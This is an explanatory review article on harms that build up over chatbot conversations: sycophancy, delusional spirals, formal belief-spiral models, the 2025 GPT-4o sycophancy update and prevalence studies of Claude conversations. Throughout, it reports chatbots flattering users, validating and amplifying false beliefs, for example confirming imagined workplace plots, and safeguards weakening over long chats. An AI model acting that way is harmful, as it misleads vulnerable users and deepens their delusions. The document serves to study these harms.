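# Harms from AI chatbots that appear only in use: how they are measured and who is responsible

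## What counts as a harm that appears only in use

Chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Some, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general assistants, and others, such as Replika, offer companionship. An *interaction harm* is a harm that arises over a series of exchanges between a person and a chatbot and need not be visible in any single reply. Examples include emotional dependence and a delusion that grows stronger over weeks of sympathetic conversation. These harms are hard to study because most safety tests examine replies one at a time. Responsibility is also hard to assign because the user contributes to the conversation too.

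In an invented case, Nora tells a chatbot that a colleague left her out of a meeting. It replies that being left out hurts and asks whether this has happened before. She describes two more incidents, and it suggests writing such things down with dates in case she wants to raise them with her manager. A week later her list has fourteen entries, including a laugh in the corridor and a moved chair. She asks for a table, and the chatbot makes one sorted by person. She asks what the entries have in common, and it answers, correctly, that most involve the same team and nearly all came after her promotion. When she mentions that her sister thinks she is reading too much into it, the chatbot replies that it is reasonable to confide in people who make her feel heard.

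A sensible personnel adviser could have given any one of those replies. Neither Nora nor the chatbot claimed there was a plot, but she now has a written record that seems to document one, and she has stopped talking to the person who doubted it.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It builds a reply one word or part of a word at a time. At every step the model computes probabilities for the possible next pieces, and the system picks one partly at random. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can continue with "right", "around" or "back". The same question may therefore get different answers. Given exactly the same messages, the chatbot might have asked Nora who else uses the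 chair.

A chatbot normally bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so the table of fourteen entries became part of the input for every later reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, when the memory feature is on, past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail can also shape a reply.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to rank instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build products on the model, and from users. An explicit request overrides defaults such as objectivity, but users and businesses cannot override the hard rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model rarely knows the user's full situation.

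The model's habits also come from ratings. Developers, the companies that train models, score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had fed into one such score, and that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Training has since become more varied, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, says that human feedback still plays a central part.

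### The definition

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes interaction harms as gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated interactions. The cumulative effect may be harmful even when each response looks benign. The paper gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every response passes the standard safety tests, but over that time the system shapes how the student makes decisions and whom the student depends on. On this account, the harm is the change in the person, and the text of the replies is evidence about what caused it.

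They describe three ways in which time matters. Small effects can add up, as when a recruiter repeatedly sees slightly biased advice. A relationship can form, so that warm replies that would be harmless once lead to attachment. And some model behaviour appears only after several turns (a turn is one message from the user or one reply), as when a chatbot begins to express humanlike desires. The third differs from the other two because if the chatbot starts to express longing at the ninth turn, a reader could object to that reply, and a nine-turn test would find it. In Nora's case, a reader could check every reply separately and find nothing wrong. Both cases fit the definition, since the harm need not show in a single reply, but they call for different tests.

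Not every change a chatbot causes is a harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard from moral philosophy under which a companion harms people if they end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second comparison, a lonely man may be better off with a chatbot that acts jealous than with none, and still count as harmed if a better-designed one would not have discouraged him from seeing friends.

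What an observer can find depends on how much they examine. At the level of the turn, Nora's case shows nothing, but at the level of the conversation, its trajectory (the path the exchange takes over many turns) is plain. The level of the user covers all her conversations and her life outside them, including her sister. The level of the population concerns what share of the chatbot's users follow a similar path. Findings at one level do not automatically hold at the next. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they would mostly have missed a dependence spread thinly over fifty short chats. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that long-term harm also differs in kind, because it alters what people expect and how they judge their own feelings, often without their noticing.

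### Neighbouring harms

A harmful output is a reply that a reader can fault without knowing who received it, such as a slur or a recipe for a weapon. In practice, the line between harmful outputs and harms that appear only in use is blurred. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Some of the harms they found, such as verbal abuse, are clear from the chatbot's replies alone. But they also classed the chatbot's role in each harmful exchange as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, according to how far it started the exchange and how involved it was, and they argue that user and chatbot can create a harm together. When the chatbot is only an enabler, a reader can tell much less from its replies alone.

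Deliberate misuse differs from interaction harm in the user's aim. Ibrahim and colleagues classify harmful uses by what the user intends and who is harmed. Someone who plans a biological attack with a model's help intends to harm others. A user who relies on an empathetic model for mental health support, and so delays seeing a professional, is harmed without intending any harm. A manager who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision also intends no harm, but harms someone else. Only the last two cases could count as interaction harm, and the last shows that the victim need not be the user. Similarly, if Nora files a complaint based on her table, her colleague is harmed too. The length of a conversation doesn't separate misuse from interaction harm, because an attacker may also need forty turns to talk a model out of a refusal.

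Whether plain factual errors count is more contested. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, treat chatbots as social actors, meaning systems that people respond to as though they had intentions. They count a false assurance that a toxic plant is edible among the harms of interaction. Ibrahim and colleagues separate factual errors from these harms. Their distinction is more useful, because anyone with a botany book can find the error about the plant in a single reply, whoever the reader was. The two accounts agree on what Alberts and colleagues call collective harm, where small slights or a repeated mistake wear a person down although no single instance would have.

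Society-wide effects fall outside the definition. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) separates chatbots' effects on individuals, such as the loss of skills, from lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A person can lose a job to chatbots without ever using one, and no transcript would record how it happened. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that studies of individual users can miss such patterns entirely.

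### Three objections to testing single replies

Ibrahim and colleagues complain that most tests are static, meaning that they score one response to one prompt. The complaint is only partly out of date. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test that covers 26 models, some of them released as late as September 2026, still takes its main score from the reply to a user's opening message. It adds a smaller set of 229 real conversations, two to five turns long, in which the first violation came after the opening turn. Longer tests find more problems. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities, and found that risk typically built up over several turns instead of appearing in one catastrophic response.

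The next objection is that tests assume a universal user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers write the prompts, and the results are taken to apply to everyone. But people differ in age, knowledge and state of mind, and models adjust to who the user appears to be. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that some models vary their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's apparent identity. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Situating Vulnerability* that the same empathic sentence may console one user, entrap a second and strengthen a delusion in a third. They write that the known cases do not have "a defective sentence" in common.

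The remaining objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can score a reply as manipulative, but finding out whether the reply changed anyone's decision requires measuring people's beliefs, moods, choices and reliance before and after the exchange. This objection is the hardest of the three to answer. Longer conversations and more varied test users partly address the other two, but a simulated user cannot be harmed, so the result from the nine chatbots shows how chatbots behave and does not establish what would have happened to a patient. Ibrahim and colleagues still see a use for cheap static tests. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern of replies to an effect, a static test can look for that pattern.

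### Hard cases

If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose once and the user takes it, the error could kill, but it is not an interaction harm, because a pharmacist would spot it in the reply alone. The definition does not depend on severity. However, Alberts and colleagues point out that people are more likely to believe a system that has been right 99% of the time, so the trust that made this one reply dangerous may have taken months to build. It still seems best to class the case by the error, since correcting the dose would have prevented the injury.

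A true answer can hurt a particular reader. The number of calories in a slice of bread is harmless information to most people but may harm someone with anorexia. If a single answer does the damage, the case falls outside the definition, which requires a series of exchanges. That result is uncomfortable, because a reviewer who saw only the reply would miss the harm, as in Nora's case. If such answers are repeated, the case falls within the definition. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that went out of service after users reported repeated advice about losing weight, restricting calories and weighing themselves often. That chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate text, so interaction harm can occur without random sampling or a language model.

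Some users ask for flattery. OpenAI's rules allow a chatbot to roast a user who asks for it, and a pep talk before a job interview is no more harmful. The request determines what the next reply should be, but not how two months of such replies will affect someone who is deciding whether to put their savings into a business. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving them one satisfies the first wish and defeats the second. A user's approval in the moment is weak evidence of whether the chatbot is helping or harming them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions.

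The most difficult case is a dependence that the user values. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts and found relational attachment, such as companionship, in 402. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists trust, emotional support and a sense of safety among the reasons users gave for keeping the model. Because these users chose to protest in public, their posts cannot show how most users felt, or whether the attached ones were worse off for having had the model. Sharma and colleagues would not call the attachment itself a harm. For them, deference, changed behaviour and even lost skills are not harmful in themselves; someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing that matters. The protest does show that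 people who depend on a product can lose it on a date that a company picks, a vulnerability that Knox and colleagues count among the harmful traits of AI companions.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition does not specify how many exchanges make a course, how large a change has to be, or how to weigh good effects against bad. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated people and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students. Knox and colleagues use the test "worse off overall", which weighs such benefits against harms to the same person, but they decline to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit.

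Definitions differ most on who decides whether a change is a harm. Ifländer and colleagues count an effect on someone's emotional life as harmful "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". They argue that long interaction can reshape a person's feelings while she still experiences them as entirely her own, so her saying that she is fine is weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues start from the person, whom they consider disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. On their account, an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's adds to the problem, even when it does so kindly.

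The two positions agree more than they seem to about delusions. Accuracy is an outside standard, so if there was no plot against Nora, both find harm, whatever she thinks. They disagree about dependence, where no fact about the world settles whether someone has been harmed. Somebody then has to apply the outside standard, and Xu and colleagues warn that labelling people as vulnerable gives others licence to override what those people say they need. The personal standard is also hard to apply, because values seldom appear in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment.

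Later regret partly solves this problem. Some users in that study sent messages the chatbot had drafted for them and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". That judgement is the person's own, and it comes from outside the conversation that produced the change. But someone still convinced of a delusion will not express regret, and someone who has died by suicide cannot, so a count based on regret would leave out many of the worst cases.

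## How chance and feedback turn ordinary conversations harmful

Two people can bring the same complaint about a colleague to the same chatbot, and only one of them ends up like Nora, with a table of fourteen incidents. One reason is that the chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may ask one of them whether there could be an innocent explanation and never ask the other.

Users' mental states and circumstances also vary. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about times when a chatbot had affected them badly. It sorted their accounts into 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour, 21 kinds of psychological impact and 15 kinds of personal context, because the same behaviour could do much more damage in one context than in another. A transcript may reveal little about the user's context. *It Is the Journey,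 Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that two users can write similar messages in very different mental states, and that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least.

The course of a conversation is another source of chance, because early accidents affect what follows. If the chatbot happens to suggest a list in its second reply, that list is still there to add to in the tenth. Even two identical users could end up in very different conversations because one sentence was sampled differently.

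### Risk over many turns

Let h_t be the probability that the harm happens at turn t, given that it has not happened before. The chance of getting through that turn unharmed is 1 − h_t. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of getting through all the turns, and the rest is the probability of harm by turn T:

P(harm by turn T) = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

Suppose a conversation has a 1 in 10,000 risk of turning harmful at each turn. Over 100 turns, the total risk is about 1%. If the risk per turn instead starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 5% each turn, it reaches about 1.25% at turn 100, and the total risk is about 23%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for a real chatbot.

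Most of the extra risk comes late in the conversation. When the risk per turn grows, the total risk is still only about 2% after 50 turns. After ten turns it is 0.13%, compared with 0.10% when the risk per turn stays constant, so a tester would need more than 100,000 ten-turn conversations to tell the two chatbots apart reliably.

The formula suits harms that happen at a particular moment, such as a user deciding to stop taking medication. Dependence has no such moment, so somebody has to choose a threshold before the formula can be applied. An average can also make it unclear who is at risk. A total of 1% might mean that every user runs a small risk, or that one user in a hundred is almost certain to come to harm.

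### The feedback loop

The risk might grow from turn to turn through a feedback loop between the user and the model. The user offers a belief, often tentatively, and the model validates it, perhaps only by restating it in firmer words. That validation becomes part of the context, the text from which the model builds its next reply, so the belief appears as something already agreed. The user takes the reply as a second opinion and returns with a stronger version of the belief, which the model validates in turn.

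The model's part in this is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating the user ahead of accuracy or the user's interests. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found it frequently in the chats of people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5%. Often they did both, rephrasing a remark and then extending it. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness could be a bar to sentience, the chatbot called the idea "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

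The loop also occurs in more ordinary settings. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT with 73 keywords related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user had told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. It called the user's feelings completely justified and praised their bravery in raising the matter. Unlike Nora, the user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

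Noshin and Sultana group the complaints into five concerns: ChatGPT induced delusions, steered the user's account of events in another direction, blamed users for its own failures, caused addiction, and gave unsupervised psychological support. They estimate that about 2.56% of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4% addiction. The discussion was already selected for sycophancy, and many posts describe a friend or relative, so these percentages do not measure how common either problem is among users. In the complaints about blame, ChatGPT did not simply agree with users. One user who kept correcting its mistakes reported that it twisted their words and repeatedly sent links to a crisis hotline.

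### Formal models of belief spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the loop needs a gullible user by simulating a user who makes no errors of reasoning. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and initially gives each answer a 50% probability. In each round she voices one answer, choosing it with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the true answer. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever most supports the answer she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability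 on new evidence.

With these settings, each report multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). If the user happens to voice the false answer first and the chatbot supports it, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice it again, and a second supporting report raises her belief to 69%. Once reports favouring the false answer outnumber those favouring the true one by twelve, her belief exceeds 99%, the paper's threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

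The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and with a fully sycophantic chatbot, half the users became convinced of the falsehood. In a sample of conversations at 80% sycophancy, some identical users moved toward the truth and others toward the false answer. A chatbot that invented claims at random did less harm because its claims did not follow the user's opinions.

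Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. The warned user estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on, but she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the pattern became easy to spot and she spiralled less often. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements misled the warned user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

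The phrase "ideal Bayesians" needs qualification, because the unwarned user reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. The warned user has a correct picture of the chatbot, so Bayesian updating limits how often she can be misled. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99. That rate is low, but the paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The paper also treats the ideal reasoner as the most robust user one could hope for, which is less convincing, because a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot does better, and so does someone who listens to other people. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier models of these spirals for leaving out every outside influence on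 the user.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a belief can harden without progress toward the truth. Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to discover the rule behind them. She guesses "increasing by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. The example is genuine, but it fits both her guess and the real rule, which is that all the numbers are even, so it could never have proved her wrong. In their model the chatbot draws each new example d₁ from what the user's current guess predicts, and she treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might see, her belief in any hypothesis h stays where the original data d₀ had left it:

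E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Such users learn nothing on average, but each becomes more confident in their initial guess. The results of an experiment with 557 people were consistent with this.

A third model has a tipping point. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's conviction by H, the logarithm of the odds she gives to the delusional view, so that H = 0 means complete uncertainty. Her own scepticism pulls H back toward zero, and feedback pushes it away with a strength a. That strength is the product of two quantities, how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much flattery sways her. When she has no prior leaning, the equation is

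dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where r measures how readily she moves between the two views unaided. For small H, sinh H is almost equal to H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)H. If a is below 2r, a slight suspicion fades. If a is above 2r it grows, until she settles into strong conviction one way or the other. Because the two quantities multiply, a user whom flattery does not move can break the loop as effectively as a chatbot that does not echo. Strong outside evidence can also pull her back. The model has not been fitted to any real user, so whether people have such a threshold is unknown. *Teacher Knows It Best* also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy itself rises with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

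Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer a more reassuring model. Users who know how far a chatbot slants its advice can correct for the slant and still use the information. In this model, sycophancy matters only when it exceeds what users are used to, or when they don't expect it. In their experiment with 1,500 people, sycophantic advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together on average.

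The two results conflict less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann's users already know the size of the slant, while the warned user in the simulation has to work it out from the same replies she is using to learn about the world. A regular user of a stable product is probably more like Conlon and Schwardmann's users, while someone whose chatbot changed last week is more like the simulated user.

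### Long conversations and saved memory

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on, which would raise the risk per turn even if the user's beliefs stayed the same. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

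The tendency of chatbots to do worse in longer conversations predates ChatGPT's current models and affects more than safety. According to Morrin and colleagues, Microsoft found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot was more likely to stray from its intended tone in longer conversations, and temporarily capped their length. They also cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which found that models performed worse over several turns than in one.

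Newer models seem to be more reliable in long conversations. In a 40-turn OpenAI test that Morrin and colleagues describe, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. A 95% rate per conversation would mean one failure in twenty conversations, but a 95% rate per reply would make at least one failure more likely than not within fourteen replies, if failures are independent.

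OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. A rate of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so either the later test was harder or the models had become less safe between the two tests. The announcement gives no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the models still fail.

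Saved memory could carry the feedback loop from one chat to the next. A new chat without it starts with none of the earlier validation in the model's input, but saved memory may add a note, for example that the user is the target of a workplace campaign. There is little evidence that this happens. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

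Memory can also protect people. The 2026 changes include "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. A request that looks innocent by itself may look worrying in light of the user's earlier chats. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

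### How training on approval produces sycophancy

If some of the scores that steer a model's training, called reward signals, come from people's approval, the model learns to do whatever earns approval. A person rating a reply can tell at once whether it is pleasant, but they will find it harder to judge whether it is true, and they cannot yet know whether it will have done them good in a month.

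According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, a model stops distinguishing emotional support from endorsement of the user's beliefs when ratings reward affirmation. "That sounds frightening" and "you are right that they are watching you" may both please a frightened user, but only the second confirms the user's belief.

Users' approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that a company can benefit from sycophancy even when agreement earns no reward. In their model, users do not know how reliable a chatbot is on their topic, and the company wants it to look as reliable on that topic as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shade some answers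 toward what users already believe. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate in the other direction. On this account, taking users' ratings out of training would not remove the commercial reason for sycophancy.

The pressure toward agreement also need not grow without limit. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But they were making choices about things like investments and donations, and someone who comes to a chatbot for comfort may want something different.

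### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

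The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

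Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably helped to cause it.

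Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with a model's personality or reliability, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

The episode is good evidence that a modest change in training can make a chatbot more sycophantic for everyone who uses it. It is weaker evidence about harms that build up slowly, because the update was live for less than a week and OpenAI did not publish how many people the update had hurt.

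### Does the chatbot only mirror the user?

A sceptic might reply that users bring the delusion with them and the chatbot only reflects it. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* notes that people have long believed that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them, and few would conclude that radios cause psychosis. One post in Noshin and Sultana's collection describes a friend who already had mental health problems and developed psychosis over several months of using ChatGPT. It is unclear from the post whether the friend would have developed psychosis anyway.

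Unlike radios, however, chatbots answer, and an answer can do harm even if it only reflects the user's views. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the sycophantic chatbot only supports the last opinion the user voiced. The simulated user starts with no delusion but spirals into one because she treats the chatbot's agreement as new evidence. Mirroring can therefore amplify a belief, and the relevant comparison is with how the same person's belief would have developed with a different conversation partner, or with none.

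If a chatbot has no effect on the user's beliefs, its delusional statements should follow hers, add little to what she has already said, and stop when hers stop. Its messages should also not help predict what she says next, once her own earlier messages are taken into account. If the chatbot amplifies her delusion, its messages should help predict what she says next, and it may also continue with the delusion after she has changed the subject.

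*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction about her next messages on 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. Removing the path from chatbot to user made the fit far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, where anything above about 8 would have been significant.

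The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but faded by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer, and exceeded the user's after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself accumulated to the largest total, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This is a problem for both the pure mirroring account and the common view that sycophancy explains everything, because a model that stays consistent with its own earlier statements can keep a delusion going without fresh prompting from the user. A new chat should interrupt this influence, unless memory carries the earlier statements over.

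The study does not prove that the chatbots made anyone worse. One series of messages can help predict another because both depend on something else, such as a change of topic that leads both the user and the chatbot to mention the delusion. The participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The labels were also rough, since human raters disagreed with about a third of the language model's decisions to mark a user message as delusional. An experiment that gave some people a more delusional chatbot would be more decisive, but Mehta and colleagues rule it out as unethical.

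The paper also notes that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails, so a reply that encourages one does not prove that contradicting it would have helped. Because the analysis covers only endorsements, it cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed.

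## Counting harmful conversations among real users

The chat logs of 19 people who experienced delusions show how a delusional spiral unfolds, but not how many users experience one. Estimating that number requires a sample of ordinary conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have both published estimates, but their percentages are not directly comparable because Anthropic's are shares of conversations and OpenAI's are shares of users and messages.

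### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these on seven scales from none to severe and wrote short descriptions of what happened. Software grouped the descriptions into clusters so that the researchers could study patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

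The first three scales in the table below cover the study's three kinds of disempowerment, in beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four describe aspects of the user's situation or attitude that Sharma and colleagues expected to make harm more likely but do not count as harms. The approximate rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Scale | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
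| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or imminent danger | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
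| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or a god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Claude validated false beliefs that users had suggested far more often than it invented them. It sometimes used words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" with people who took technical glitches and events at work as proof of a plot against them. The distortion grew during most of these conversations. When users handed over moral judgements or decisions, the severity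 more often stayed the same.

Rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for. If 5% of conversations are about relationships, with a rate of 8%, and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, the overall rate is about 0.9%. If relationship conversations grow to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises to 1.25%, even though Claude behaves exactly as before.

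### Potential harm and actual harm

All the rates in the table measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows how a conversation affected the person. Sharma and colleagues compare the chatbot's position to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

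When a conversation had moderate or severe potential, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs of *actualised* harm. For beliefs, this meant that the user seemed to have adopted a false idea and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, it often meant that the user regretted a message Claude had drafted. The model found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. It found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

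Signs of actual harm from reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of the whole sample, or about 720 conversations. That is roughly one in ten of the 7,200 or so conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. For action distortion the share was about one in fifty. The 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe, because the search for actual harm also covered moderate cases.

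Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because the model could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Someone who loses a friend by sending a message Claude wrote may never go back to tell Claude. Others do not realise anything has gone wrong, and most users who acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. If Nora files a complaint against her colleague and never mentions it to the chatbot, her conversation counts as potential harm at most. The search also skipped every conversation with only mild potential for harm.

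This reasoning holds only if false detections are rare, and the evidence for that is thin. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until it agreed with them on a handful of known cases. They then argued that a model prone to false detections would have produced many more detections. The low count does mean that false detections make up at most 0.048% of conversations, but it doesn't rule out that every detection was false.

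### Users' ratings and the trend over time

The finding that users rated potentially distorting conversations above average comes from Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which share the whole conversation with Anthropic. Ratings were above average even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They were below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but this is partly a product of the method, because the model used expressions of regret as one of those signs.

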